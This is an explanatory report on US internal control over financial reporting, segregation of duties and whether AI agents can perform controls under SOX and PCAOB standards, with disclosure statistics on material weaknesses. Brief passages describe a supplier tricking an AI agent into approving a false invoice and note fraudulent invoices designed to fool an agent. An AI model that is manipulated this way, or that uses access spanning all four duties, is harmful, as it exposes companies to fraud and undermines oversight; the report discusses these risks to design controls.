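# AI agents, segregation of duties and internal control over financial reporting

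## Internal control, segregation of duties and the people who perform controls

Internal control over financial reporting is the process a company uses to gain reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Most of it consists of small tasks that people repeat all year, such as approving a payment or comparing the cash account with the bank's records and investigating any differences. US law requires listed companies to maintain these controls, assess them every year and publish the result. The party that carries out a control is called the control performer. For most of the subject's history, this was a person or a program that followed fixed rules. AI agents now do some of this work. They are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Whether a company can count an agent as a control performer depends on what controls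 are for and why companies have long refused to let one person handle a payment from beginning to end.

### One invoice, from supplier set-up to reconciliation

A company that pays 100,000 supplier invoices a year might receive a $4,800 bill from a firm that sells pump seals. Before the company can pay it, someone has to enter the seller's legal name, tax number and bank account in the supplier file. A buyer places a purchase order, and a warehouse worker signs for the delivery. When the invoice arrives, a clerk compares it with the order and the delivery receipt, which accountants call a three-way match. The manager responsible for the maintenance budget approves the bill. The treasury team releases the money, and a bookkeeper records the expense and the payment in the general ledger, the company's master record of its accounts. At the end of the month, an accountant who was not involved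 in any of these steps compares the ledger's cash account with the bank statement and investigates any differences.

These steps involve four duties. Authorization is deciding that the company should pay this supplier this amount. It includes supplier set-up, which determines whom the company can pay. Custody is control of the asset, which for an invoice means the power to move money out of the bank account. Recording is entering the transaction in the books. Reconciliation is comparing two records that different parties keep, here the ledger and the bank statement. Segregation of duties means dividing the four so that no single party can both commit and hide an error or a fraud. Each pair of duties creates a different risk when one person performs both.

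| One person holds | Fraud this allows | Honest error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier set-up and invoice approval | Create a shell company and approve its bills | A mistyped bank account that no second reader sees |
| Authorization and custody | Approve a sham invoice and send the money | A payment that differs from the amount on the invoice |
| Authorization and recording | Approve a private purchase and book it as maintenance | An expense in the wrong account or the wrong year |
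| Authorization and reconciliation | Approve an improper payment, then accept it as valid at month-end | A duplicate invoice that looks right twice to the same eyes |
| Custody and recording | Divert a payment and book it as paid to a real supplier | A payment that left the bank twice and entered the ledger once |
| Custody and reconciliation | Divert a payment and explain the gap as a timing difference | A payment the bank returned and nobody reissued |
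| Recording and reconciliation | Leave invoices out of the books to flatter profit, and sign off the accounts as complete | A false balancing entry that makes two records agree |

The last pair is among the most dangerous for financial reporting, even though it gives nobody access to cash. A bookkeeper who also reconciles cannot steal the $4,800, but can misstate the accounts by any amount and certify them as correct.

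### What the second party adds

Dividing duties is meant to guard against both dishonesty and mistakes. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of US listed companies, argues in its primer *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) that two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, and less likely to get the same transaction wrong in the same way.

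A second approver catches more mistakes when the two people check invoices differently. Suppose the clerk passes 1% of the company's invoices with something wrong in them, or 1,000 a year. If the approving manager overlooks one faulty invoice in ten, independently of the clerk's errors, 100 get through. But if the manager trusts the same convincing letterhead that the clerk trusted, they miss the same invoices, and the number that gets through rises towards 1,000, even though each one carries two signatures.

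Segregation of duties also makes fraud harder, because a clerk who wants to steal must find a partner, disclose the plan and share the money, and the person approached may refuse or report it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, revised its *Federal Internal Control Standards* in May 2025. The standards treat segregation as a defence against management override, meaning a manager's use of rank to get round a control, but note that the defence is never absolute because employees can act together. GAO writes these standards for federal agencies and keeps them in line with the private-sector framework described below, so they serve here as a second statement of common practice.

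### Kinds of control

Accountants sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an error or fraud before it happens. One of the Center for Audit Quality's examples is the rule that whoever initiates a payment may not also sign the cheque. A detective control, such as a monthly bank reconciliation, finds the problem afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. It adds that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is then corrected. A detective control can protect the financial statements even when it acts too late to protect cash. If a company pays a sham supplier in March and finds out in April, the money may be gone, but the annual accounts can still be right.

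Controls also differ in who or what performs them. GAO calls a control manual if people perform it without relying on the organization's information technology, and automated if the software performs it, as when the payment system blocks any invoice that lacks a matching order. In an IT-dependent manual control, a person acts on information from a system. For example, a supervisor might review a weekly report of invoices above $10,000 with no purchase order. If the report leaves out a subsidiary, the supervisor won't see that subsidiary's invoices, however carefully they read it, which is why the Center for Audit Quality asks companies to check the source data, logic and settings behind such reports. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable because they are less prone to human error.

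The reliability of automated controls depends on IT general controls, which are the controls over access, system changes and operations. Suppose the matching software tolerates a 2% difference between order and invoice, and a programmer can raise the figure to 50% without anyone's consent. The software would still check all 100,000 invoices but would stop almost none of them. Companies therefore segregate duties within the technology department too, so that the person who writes a change is not the one who puts it into use.

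A management review control relies more on judgment than other detective controls do. A responsible person compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates what looks wrong, for instance by checking each month's maintenance spending against the budget. How much the review can catch depends on its precision. The Center for Audit Quality lists several factors that affect precision, including how aggregated the figures are, how predictable they are, and how large a difference must be before the reviewer investigates. A manager who investigates only differences above $50,000 will miss smaller ones, such as the pump seals.

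Small firms often cannot divide the work. In an office of three, the person who enters suppliers may also pay them, and the chief executive is involved enough in the bookkeeping to override anyone. Such a firm needs a compensating control, which makes up for the missing division. For example, the owner might receive the bank statement directly and check every payment on it. *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the audit regulator PCAOB, allows auditors to consider compensating controls when judging how serious a gap is, but only if the controls are precise enough to prevent or catch an error that could be material, so a quick look at the total once a year would not count.

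### From the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act to COSO

Internal control began as an auditors' term. As audits moved from checking every transaction to testing samples, auditors needed to know how far they could trust a company's own checks, according to *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), a rule release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress made internal control a legal duty in December 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which ended what the SEC Historical Society describes as a scandal over corporate payments. The Act applied to every company that filed with the SEC, including those with no foreign business. After frauds and sudden failures in the 1980s, five accounting and finance associations sponsored the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), known as the Treadway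 Commission after its chairman, James Treadway. It held that the company and its top management were primarily responsible for reliable reporting, and it called for a management report on internal control in every annual report. The sponsors, as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), published a framework for internal control in 1992. The management report became a legal requirement only with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, as Corporate Compliance Insights recounts. SOX added a duty to assess controls and report on them publicly, but it barely changed the duty to have them, as Ge and McVay (2005) observe in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*.

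Most US companies assess their internal control against COSO's revised framework, *Internal Control* (2013). It defines internal control as a process that a board, managers and other personnel carry out to gain reasonable assurance about an organization's objectives. The framework stresses that control involves people and their actions, not just manuals, systems and forms.

The framework has five components, and the invoice company needs all of them. The control environment is the set of standards and structures that the board and senior managers establish. It is reflected in how the company treats a plant manager who splits a $12,000 order in two to stay under an approval limit. Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, such as a forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank account. Control activities are the approvals, matches and reconciliations. Information and communication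 covers the data those controls use and how clerks learn that an approval limit has changed. Monitoring activities test whether the other components still work, for example when an internal auditor checks 40 paid invoices for missing approvals.

The components comprise 17 principles, five of which directly concern the people who perform controls. Under principle 3, management sets up reporting lines and suitable authorities and responsibilities, with board oversight. For the pump-seal invoice, that means a written limit on the amount the maintenance manager may approve. Principle 4 is a commitment to attract, develop and keep competent people. The manager has to know roughly what seals cost and how many pumps the plant has, or the approval is a formality. Under principle 5, the organization holds individuals accountable for their part in internal control, so each approval is recorded under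 the approver's name, and careless approval has consequences for pay or position.

Principle 10 concerns the choice of control activities that reduce risks to an acceptable level, which normally include segregation of duties. Principle 11 requires general controls over technology, including the matching software and whoever can alter it. Neither needs much adjustment when software does more of the work. Principles 4 and 5 are harder to apply to agents because their wording refers to individuals. A company can test an agent's competence, but it cannot hold the agent accountable by cutting its pay. This matters because COSO requires every relevant principle to be present and functioning, and a company with a major deficiency in any one of them cannot conclude that its internal control is effective.

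### Material weakness and adverse assessment

Control deficiencies vary in severity. A control deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements promptly. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness is the most severe category, which the PCAOB defines as a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. Studies from the first years of SOX, such as Ge and McVay's, quote the wording of an earlier audit standard, "more than a remote likelihood". The two phrases set the same threshold, because both take their terms from the accounting rule on contingencies, which sorts likelihood into remote, reasonably possible and probable.

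Whether a weakness is material depends on what could happen, so a company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are accurate. Suppose one clerk in the invoice company can both add suppliers and approve bills of up to $5,000. If 60,000 of the 100,000 invoices fall within that limit and average $1,500, then $90 million of payments a year depends on that clerk's honesty and care. The auditor considers this exposure and any compensating control, as well as any money that has gone missing.

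If a company has even one material weakness, management must report that internal control over financial reporting is not effective. An auditor engaged to examine the controls must also issue an adverse opinion on them, however well the other controls work.

### Where an AI agent could sit

Software has matched invoices for decades, so automation itself is not new. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) distinguishes rule-based bots, which execute predefined tasks, from generative models, whose output is probabilistic. It also describes agents that coordinate and perform multi-step tasks with little human input. In its example, the system pulls balances from the ledgers, runs the reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks, escalates exceptions and assembles the package for a reviewer.

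An agent could perform any step in processing the pump-seal invoice. It could read the supplier's registration form, check the tax number and fill in the supplier file. At the matching stage, it could work out that "12 boxes of 10" on the order and "120 units" on the invoice are the same delivery, whereas a system using fixed rules would hold the invoice for a clerk. It could approve the invoice, release the payment, choose the ledger account and, at month-end, explain the differences between the books and the bank.

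An AI agent fits awkwardly into the usual categories of manual and automated controls. It exercises something like the judgment of a person performing a manual control, but it also depends on IT general controls, because anyone who can edit its instructions can change how it treats hundreds of later invoices. Automated controls are usually trusted because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same invoice every time, but an agent may not. An agent with log-ins to the supplier file, the approval queue, the bank and the ledger also holds all four duties at once, even if the organization chart separates them.

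The agent's role also depends on how its output is used. When an agent drafts the invoice match and a manager decides whether to pay, the agent is a preparer and the manager still performs the control. If the manager's approval is removed, or the manager just clicks through 400 items a day, the company is relying on the agent to catch problems with the invoices, and the agent is performing the control in practice.

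## What US law and audit standards require of a control performer

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC's rules under it and the PCAOB's standard for auditing internal control do not mention AI agents. They date from 2002 to 2007 and refer to officers, personnel and persons. A company whose agent approves invoices therefore has to work out how wording about people applies to the agent. It also has to produce evidence that the control works, which is harder.

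### The officers' duties under SOX

Section 302 of SOX requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. According to the SEC's *Definition of the Term Significant Deficiency*, they certify, among other things, that they have designed internal controls so that material information reaches them, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies. They must also disclose any fraud, however small, that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in internal control. Read literally, this requirement covers fraud by a payables clerk who colludes with a supplier, but not fraud by a supplier who tricks an AI agent into approving a false bill. The officers might still have to disclose the gap in controls that let the bill through.

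Section 404(a) requires management to publish an annual assessment of the company's internal control over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to examine the controls and give its own opinion, though smaller and some newly listed companies are exempt. Section 906 adds a second certification, in which officers state that a report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), this certification must accompany every periodic report that contains financial statements. An officer who signs it knowing that it is untrue faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful. Because the offence requires this knowledge, an agent's misreading of invoices does not by itself make the officer guilty.

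None of these duties passes to the person or agent performing a control. If the invoice company replaces its approving manager with an agent, the same two officers sign the same certifications but rely on different evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights' *When AI Writes the Numbers* distinguishes a language model that summarizes board papers, where a person still makes the decision, from one that proposes journal entries, where the output becomes part of the record that the officer attests to. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Uniqus, lists more triggers. It places an agent within internal control over financial reporting if the agent carries out or supports a control, supplies information that a control uses, handles a transaction, alters reference data, or could otherwise affect a significant account. An agent that only updates suppliers' bank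 details would be in scope, even though it never approves a payment.

### Whether "personnel" and "person" exclude an agent

Rule 13a-15(f) under the Securities Exchange Act defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that a company's top officers design or supervise and that is "effected by the issuer's board of directors, management and other personnel". The PCAOB's AS 2201 repeats this definition and also requires the auditor to determine whether "the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence". If the person lacks either, the company has a deficiency in operation, even if the control is well designed. The standard also describes internal control as a process that "involves human diligence and compliance".

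One could argue from the words "personnel" and "authority" that an AI agent cannot perform a control at all, because personnel are people who work for a company, and a company gives authority to someone it can later hold accountable. On this view, an agent's approval does not count, and a company that relies on it has a control deficiency.

That argument would also disqualify matching software, which isn't a person either but which auditors have accepted as a control for decades. Under AS 2201, auditors are to consider whether a control "relies on performance by an individual or is automated", and to expect lower risk from an automated control if the general controls around it work. The legal definition also applies to the process as a whole, not to each control within it. Personnel put internal control into effect when they choose the matching software, set its 2% tolerance and follow up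 the invoices it blocks, and they can do the same for an agent.

A change in the competence test's wording slightly favours this reading. The earlier audit standard, published in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), referred to a performer's "authority or qualifications", and AS 2201 replaced "qualifications" with "competence". An agent cannot hold an accounting qualification, but a company can measure the agent's competence on past invoices. The change is only weak evidence, because the drafters probably weren't thinking of software.

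The acceptance of automated controls does not settle whether an agent can perform a control. Matching software applies a rule that people set beforehand, such as paying an invoice if it agrees with the order and the receipt within 2%. An agent that decides whether "emergency seal kit" on an invoice fits "pump maintenance parts" on the order is making a decision that nobody made in advance. This matters because the definition of internal control over financial reporting in AS 2201 includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorized. A written rule that lets the agent approve matched invoices of up to $5,000 from existing suppliers could provide that assurance. If the agent were instructed to approve whatever looks reasonable, it would set its own limits, and management would have difficulty showing that the payments followed its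 authorization.

So US law and audit standards do not rule out an AI agent performing a control, provided the company can trace the agent's authority to a management decision and demonstrate that the agent is competent.

### Four ways to classify an agent

A company could classify an agent as a control performer like an employee, an automated control, a tool for a human performer or an outside service. In every case, management must keep enough documentation to support its annual assessment. The SEC's guidance for managers (2007) offers one accepted way to do that assessment, but it predates agents. The table applies the existing rules to each classification.

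| Agent treated as | What management documents | What the auditor tests | Who answers for failure inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performer like an employee | Approval limit, results of competence tests, a record of each decision | Authority, competence and a sample of decisions | The manager who delegated the approval |
| Automated control | Model version, instructions, settings, reference data and every change to them | The control's logic, and general controls over access and changes | The system's owner and whoever approves changes |
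| Tool for a human performer | What the person checks, against which records, and how they resolve exceptions | The person's review, and the accuracy and completeness of the agent's output | The reviewer |
| Outside service | Which risks the vendor's controls cover and which the company must cover itself | A service auditor's report, the company's checks on the output, or the vendor's controls | The manager who oversees the vendor |

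Treating the agent as an employee directs attention to whether it can do the work. The PCAOB lists changes in the key personnel who perform a control among the factors that raise its risk. A new model version would be such a change, since it in effect replaces the employee. The comparison fails on accountability. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish and asks staff what they understand the procedures to require. The auditor can ask an agent the same questions, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it reached an earlier decision. The comparison can also make agents seem more independent of each other than they are. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that when several agents share a model, one flaw in it can affect them all.

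KPMG recommends treating agents as "privileged system actors", with as little access as the task allows, a trace of every action and a way for people to stop them. This is similar to how automated controls are treated, but agents require more documentation than ordinary software. That documentation includes logs of the model and its version, the prompts, the main inputs and outputs, and the approvals, according to Deloitte's summary of COSO's recent guidance, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

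If the agent is only a tool, a person remains the control performer and the wording of AS 2201 causes no difficulty. But that person has to be able to disagree with the agent, and a manager who sees only the line "order, receipt and invoice agree" has no basis for doing so. The company needs to give the manager the documents and keep a record of the invoices the manager queried. Auditors have struggled with management review controls like this one even without AI. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, named management review among the areas with persistent audit problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

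Companies that switch on an agent inside a vendor's accounting software will often have to treat it as an outside service too. If a vendor's services are part of the company's information system, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider the vendor's activities when deciding what evidence is necessary. The usual evidence is a SOC 1 report by the vendor's own auditor. A report that describes the vendor's controls without testing them is not evidence that they operate. The auditor must also consider how much time has passed since the tests. If the report covers the year to September and the vendor changes the model in November, the tests covered a different agent from the one running at year-end.

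KPMG says that standard SOC 1 reports may not address risks specific to agents, and that general AI certifications usually don't cover the points in a process where financial errors arise. The company may then need to add its own human checks. Its auditor cannot shift responsibility to the service auditor, because AS 2201 bars the auditor from referring to the service auditor's report in its opinion. The company's officers still certify the controls, even if a vendor owes the company damages under their contract.

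These classifications overlap. The same agent can come from a vendor, run under the technology department's change controls and decide which invoices to pay. If the agent itself makes the decision, the safest course is for the company to require both the evidence of competence it would want from an employee and the change controls it would want over software.

### Why one test can suffice for a fixed rule

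Auditors often test an automated control only once for each kind of transaction. An auditor might give the matching software one invoice 1.9% above the order and another 2.1% above it, and check that the software passes the first and holds the second. Because the software makes the same comparison every time, the result applies to all 100,000 invoices, as long as nobody changes the program or the tolerance.

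In later years, the auditor may be able to skip the test, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. After testing the control once to set a baseline, the auditor may conclude that it still works if the general controls over program changes, access and operations remain effective and the auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed. Benchmarking suits a control that corresponds to a defined program, rarely changes, and has a reliable record of when the company last put a new version into use. The auditor also has to consider the data the program uses, since a correct interest calculation gives wrong answers if someone corrupts the table of rates.

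Variable output makes it harder for an auditor to generalize from one tested invoice to the rest. The company can adjust the model's settings to make an agent's answers to the same invoice more consistent, but one test would still not be enough, because the agent may treat two similar invoices differently. It might deduct a 10% credit that appears on a separate line and miss the same credit in a footnote. The auditor can read a fixed rule to see which differences matter, but an agent has no comparable rule, so a correct answer on one invoice is weak evidence about the next.

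Model updates undermine an auditor's reliance on tests of an agent from earlier years. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the vendor does not let customers alter the source code. But when an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor can change the model even though the customer cannot. Edits to the agent's instructions, tools or reference documents may also change its behaviour. A company can fix the model version, where the vendor allows it, and rerun a standard set of test invoices after every change. This gives the auditor a baseline only for the version tested.

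The date of an update also matters, because the auditor's opinion on controls applies at year-end. Suppose the company switches models on 21 December and its year ends on the 31st. The new model will process about 3,000 invoices by year-end, more than enough for a sample. But under AS 2201, a new control should also have operated long enough for the auditor to assess it, and eleven days may not include a disputed delivery or a supplier's annual rebate.

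### What 25 correct invoices prove

If a single test is not enough, the auditor can sample the agent's decisions, as for a human performer. AS 2201 sets no sample size and instead ties the amount of evidence to the control's risk. For a control that operates many times a day, 25 items is a common choice. Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the agent's decisions at random and finds all of them correct. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^25. The upper bound at 90% confidence is the error rate at which that chance falls to 10%:

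(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.10, so *p* = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) ≈ 0.088

The auditor can therefore be 90% confident that the agent errs on no more than about 8.8% of invoices. A company with 100,000 invoices could still have up to about 8,800 errors.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.5% of invoices, or 500 a year. The chance that a sample of 25 contains at least one error is 1 − 0.995^25, or about 12%, so about 88% of the time the auditor would find no errors.

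| Invoices tested, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate, 90% confidence | Chance of seeing an error if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 12% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 26% |
| 460 | 0.5% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to a human clerk, so it is not an argument against agents in particular. Auditors combine samples of 25 with other evidence, such as reconciliations and budget reviews, rather than relying on the samples to find error rates of 0.5%. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without being perfect. If each of the 500 errors is a $1,500 overpayment, they total $750,000, which could be immaterial at a large company.

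Agents worsen two of the sample's limitations. First, an agent may misread every invoice from one supplier in the same way, so that the errors accumulate in one account, whereas mistakes by several clerks tend to scatter and partly cancel out. Second, the calculation assumes a single, stable performer. If the company used four model versions during the year, a sample of 25 would contain about six decisions by each. Even if all six were correct, the upper bound on that version's error rate would be about 32%.

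A random sample is also weak evidence of whether an approver catches bad invoices, because it may not contain any. If 1% of invoices are faulty, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 25 would contain no faulty ones 78% of the time, and an agent that approved everything would then pass the test.

A better test is to give the agent 45 invoices with planted errors, such as altered bank accounts, inflated quantities or duplicate invoice numbers. If the agent stops all 45, the company can be 90% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of faults like these. The company can easily repeat the test after each update to the agent, whereas a manager would soon tire of repeated tests. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than a fraudulent invoice designed to fool the agent.

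### Six gaps between SOX and autonomous agents

Alex Li argues that agents cause a deeper problem than these testing methods can solve. Li identifies what SOX, the PCAOB's standards and the COSO framework assume about controls, then looks for properties of agents that break those assumptions, a method the paper calls assumption-violation mapping. The frameworks assume that people design, operate and monitor controls, that a company can identify who operated each one, and that auditors can reconstruct the evidence. Li finds six structural gaps, and the central finding is "epistemic opacity in the certification chain". Li argues that a chief executive's certification means less if important parts of financial reporting depend on decisions whose logic is opaque, varies between runs or cannot be reconstructed.

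AS 2201 provides for entirely automated controls, so the assumption that controls have human operators is too broad as a description of the rules. It is more accurate for design and monitoring, which the legal definition of internal control over financial reporting places under the officers' supervision. But a company can have people design and monitor a control while an agent operates it.

Companies can largely fix the problem of identifying the operator by giving each agent and employee a separate identity. If three agents and a payables clerk share one log-in, nobody can tell afterwards which of them approved an invoice. KPMG warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. Separate identities do not establish who is accountable for an agent's decision, so the company has to name that person in advance.

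In another version of the argument, Li says SOX rests on a stronger assumption, that control activities are "deterministic, observable, and reproducible". Controls that depend on human judgment have never met that standard. A manager reviewing the maintenance budget may query a $60,000 difference one month and accept a similar one the next, and nobody can inspect the reasoning in the manager's head. Chief executives have certified such controls since SOX took effect. They rely on an evaluation of the process, and reasonable assurance does not require them to follow every decision in it.

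The concern about reconstructing evidence is more persuasive, but how serious it is depends on the control. The PCAOB ranks re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, as the strongest test. For a three-way match, the auditor needs only the order, the receipt and the invoice, and can check the agent's answer even if the vendor has since retired the model. Re-performance is harder when the control requires judging an estimate, such as how much to set aside for disputed bills. Several answers may be defensible, and the auditor needs to know what information the agent had and which differences it investigated. If the company did not record these at the time, it may be unable to show that the control operated at all.

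The gaps Li identifies are therefore mostly problems of evidence. They are a good reason for companies to start with controls whose results someone else can check, but they don't show that SOX bars agents from performing controls.

### The regulators' position in late 2026

Neither regulator has told companies how to classify an agent. The PCAOB has had a research project on data and technology since at least May 2021, when the PCAOB (2021) published an update. The project aims to assess whether the use of technology by auditors and the companies they audit calls for guidance, new standards or other action, according to the PCAOB's *Data and Technology*. In November 2026, the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* still included the project but had no project to rewrite AS 2201. Amendments to that standard take effect on 15 December 2026, but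 they do not change the wording about the person performing a control.

The same agenda includes planned staff guidance on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The PCAOB intends it to cover auditors' own use of AI and how a company's use of AI in financial reporting affects its audit. The second part could address agents that perform controls, although staff guidance would explain the existing standard without changing it. Much of the pressure on the board has concerned auditors' own use of AI. In the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member called for clear principles on auditors' AI tools, such as those that examine every journal entry. By May 2026, audit firms were asking for similar guidance, Bloomberg Law reported.

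In May 2026, the SEC proposed reducing the number of companies whose controls an auditor must examine. Soyoung Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* that section 404(b) would apply only to large accelerated filers, the SEC's category for the biggest listed companies. The proposal would also raise the category's threshold from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. To qualify, a company would have to exceed the threshold two years in a row and have filed reports for at least five years. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October.

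About 60% of the companies now subject to section 404(b) would become exempt under the proposal, according to an SEC estimate in the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. In a comment letter opposing the proposal in its current form, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) says that about 81% of domestic companies would need no attestation by default. His figure is higher because it includes companies that are already exempt. He also questions whether Congress authorized the SEC to exempt so many companies by redefining its filer categories.

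If the SEC adopts the proposal, newly exempt companies will still have to assess their controls under section 404(a), and their officers will still sign the certifications under sections 302 and 906. But no outside auditor will have to give an opinion on whether an agent has the authority and competence to approve invoices. The auditor of the financial statements could test the agent's work in order to rely on it, or ignore the control and check the recorded payments directly. In the second case, management's tests would be the only evidence that the agent's control works.

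## Which controls fail most often in company disclosures

A company that finds a material weakness must disclose it, and the filing usually describes what went wrong. Researchers and data firms have sorted these descriptions into categories since 2002, and the most common problems depend heavily on company size. Small companies mostly report too few trained accountants and too little segregation of duties. Companies large enough to need an auditor's opinion on their controls report IT problems nearly as often as staffing problems, and many of the IT problems involve who has access to which systems.

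### Disclosures before section 404

Ge and McVay's sample runs from August 2002 to November 2004. Officers already had to certify their companies' reports under section 302, but section 404 did not yet require auditors to report on internal control. Ge and McVay searched annual reports for the terms "material weakness" and "internal control", added cases that *Compliance Week* had collected from other filings, and found 261 companies. They counted each problem a company described as a separate deficiency and sorted the 493 deficiencies into nine types, with a remainder too vague to classify.

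| Type of deficiency | Number | Share of the 493 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific accounts | 119 | 24% |
| Training and staffing | 82 | 17% |
| Period-end reporting and accounting policies | 68 | 14% |
| Revenue recognition | 55 | 11% |
| Segregation of duties | 45 | 9% |
| Account reconciliation | 45 | 9% |
| Subsidiaries | 35 | 7% |
| Senior management | 23 | 5% |
| Technology | 14 | 3% |
| No detail given | 7 | 1% |

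The largest category is based on where errors arose rather than why. Of the affected accounts, 35 were receivables or payables and another 35 were inventory. If a clerk at the invoice company both approved and recorded bills, the company might describe the problem as a weakness in accounts payable or as a lack of segregation of duties, and its wording would determine the category. The training category is closer to a cause, since most of the companies in it lacked people who knew US accounting rules and SEC requirements well enough, especially for complicated items such as derivatives and income taxes.

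Segregation problems were spread almost evenly across company sizes in the sample. When Ge and McVay divided the disclosing companies into five groups by market value, each group had between 18% and 20.5% of the segregation cases. Reconciliation and training problems were more common among the smallest companies, which had 27.5% and 26.5% of them, respectively. Ge and McVay note that poor segregation only sometimes occurs alongside a shortage of accounting staff. Banks had 14.3% of the segregation cases but only 7.6% of all deficiencies. However, these comparisons cover only companies that had disclosed a weakness, and those companies tended to be small, with a median market value of $131 million, against $235 million for other listed companies.

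### The first two years of section 404

In the *Journal of Accountancy*, Scarborough and Taylor analysed the first two years of management reports under section 404, when the smallest listed companies did not yet have to report. In the first year, 598 of 3,801 companies (15.7%) reported ineffective controls, and in the second, 402 of 3,907 (10.3%). Audit Analytics, a firm that compiles data from filings, coded the reports and could place one company under several headings.

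Nearly all the companies with ineffective controls had misapplied an accounting rule, and nearly all had poor documentation, policies or procedures. These categories are so broad that they do little to distinguish one failure from another. Problems with accounting staff and training were cited by 48.8% of the companies in the first year and 58.2% in the second. The share citing IT problems rose from 16.4% to 21.4%, while the share citing segregation of duties fell from 15.7% to 14.9%.

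The number of companies citing late or inadequate reconciliations fell by about 78%, from 83 in the first year to 18 in the second, while the number citing staff and training fell by about 20%, from 292 to 234. A likely reason is that reconciling accounts mostly takes staff time, which a company can add within a year by hiring temporary help or moving people from other work, whereas expertise in tax accounting takes longer to acquire.

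### Small companies join the data

Non-accelerated filers, the SEC's category for the smallest listed companies, began publishing management assessments for financial years ending after 15 December 2007 and now account for most of the totals. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) counted 1,740 companies whose managers judged their controls ineffective in fiscal 2022, or 24.4% of all those that reported. It sorts control problems into 21 categories and lists accounting errors, such as mistakes in revenue, separately in another 28. Staffing was the most common control problem, cited in 67.6% of adverse assessments, followed by segregation of duties (57.8%), inadequate disclosure controls (35.8%) and IT (22.4%).

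The order is different for the 257 companies that received an adverse opinion from their auditor. IT problems were the most common, at 54.5%, followed by staffing at 53.7%, and segregation of duties was fourth at 39.3%. Of the 1,477 companies that issued an adverse report without an auditor's opinion, 70.0% cited staffing and 61.1% cited segregation of duties. IT was not among their top five problems.

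Among companies that reported weaknesses, the share citing segregation of duties rose from 15.7% in the first year of section 404 to 57.8% in 2022. A little under half of that increase comes from the arrival of small companies, since the share among companies with an auditor's opinion rose only to 39.3%. Even this smaller increase overstates how much the problem grew, because the group of companies with weaknesses was much smaller in 2022. The table below therefore shows the share of all reporting companies, with 2022 figures estimated from Audit Analytics' published rates.

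| Group | Segregation, share of companies with ineffective controls | Segregation, share of all companies | IT, share of companies with ineffective controls | IT, share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404, first year | 15.7% | 2.5% | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Section 404, second year | 14.9% | 1.5% | 21.4% | 2.2% |
| 2022, with auditor's opinion | 39.3% | about 3% | 54.5% | about 4% |
| 2022, management report only | 61.1% | about 24% | below 17.1% | below 7% |

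The share of larger companies disclosing a segregation weakness was only slightly higher in 2022 than at the start of the period, while IT weaknesses had become clearly more common. About one in four companies without an auditor's opinion disclosed a segregation weakness, roughly eight times the rate among companies with an opinion.

Comparisons over such a long period are rough. Only two companies cited inadequate disclosure controls in the first year of section 404 and one in the second, but more than a third of adverse assessments cited them in 2022. The jump almost certainly reflects changes in how the disclosures are written or coded, as well as any real deterioration.

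### The newest figures

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports for financial years ending up to June 2025. Of these, 238 (7%) disclosed at least one material weakness, for a total of 507. KPMG grouped the weaknesses by theme and counted a company under every theme that applied to it. Among the companies that disclosed a weakness, 98% had problems with documentation, policies and procedures, which again affected nearly all of them.

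The share of these companies citing IT issues rose from 31% in 2021 to 40%, 52%, 54% and then 58% in 2025. The number of companies citing them rose from about 43 to about 138. KPMG attributes part of the increase to companies including more systems in their assessments. Each added system has its own log-ins and updates to control.

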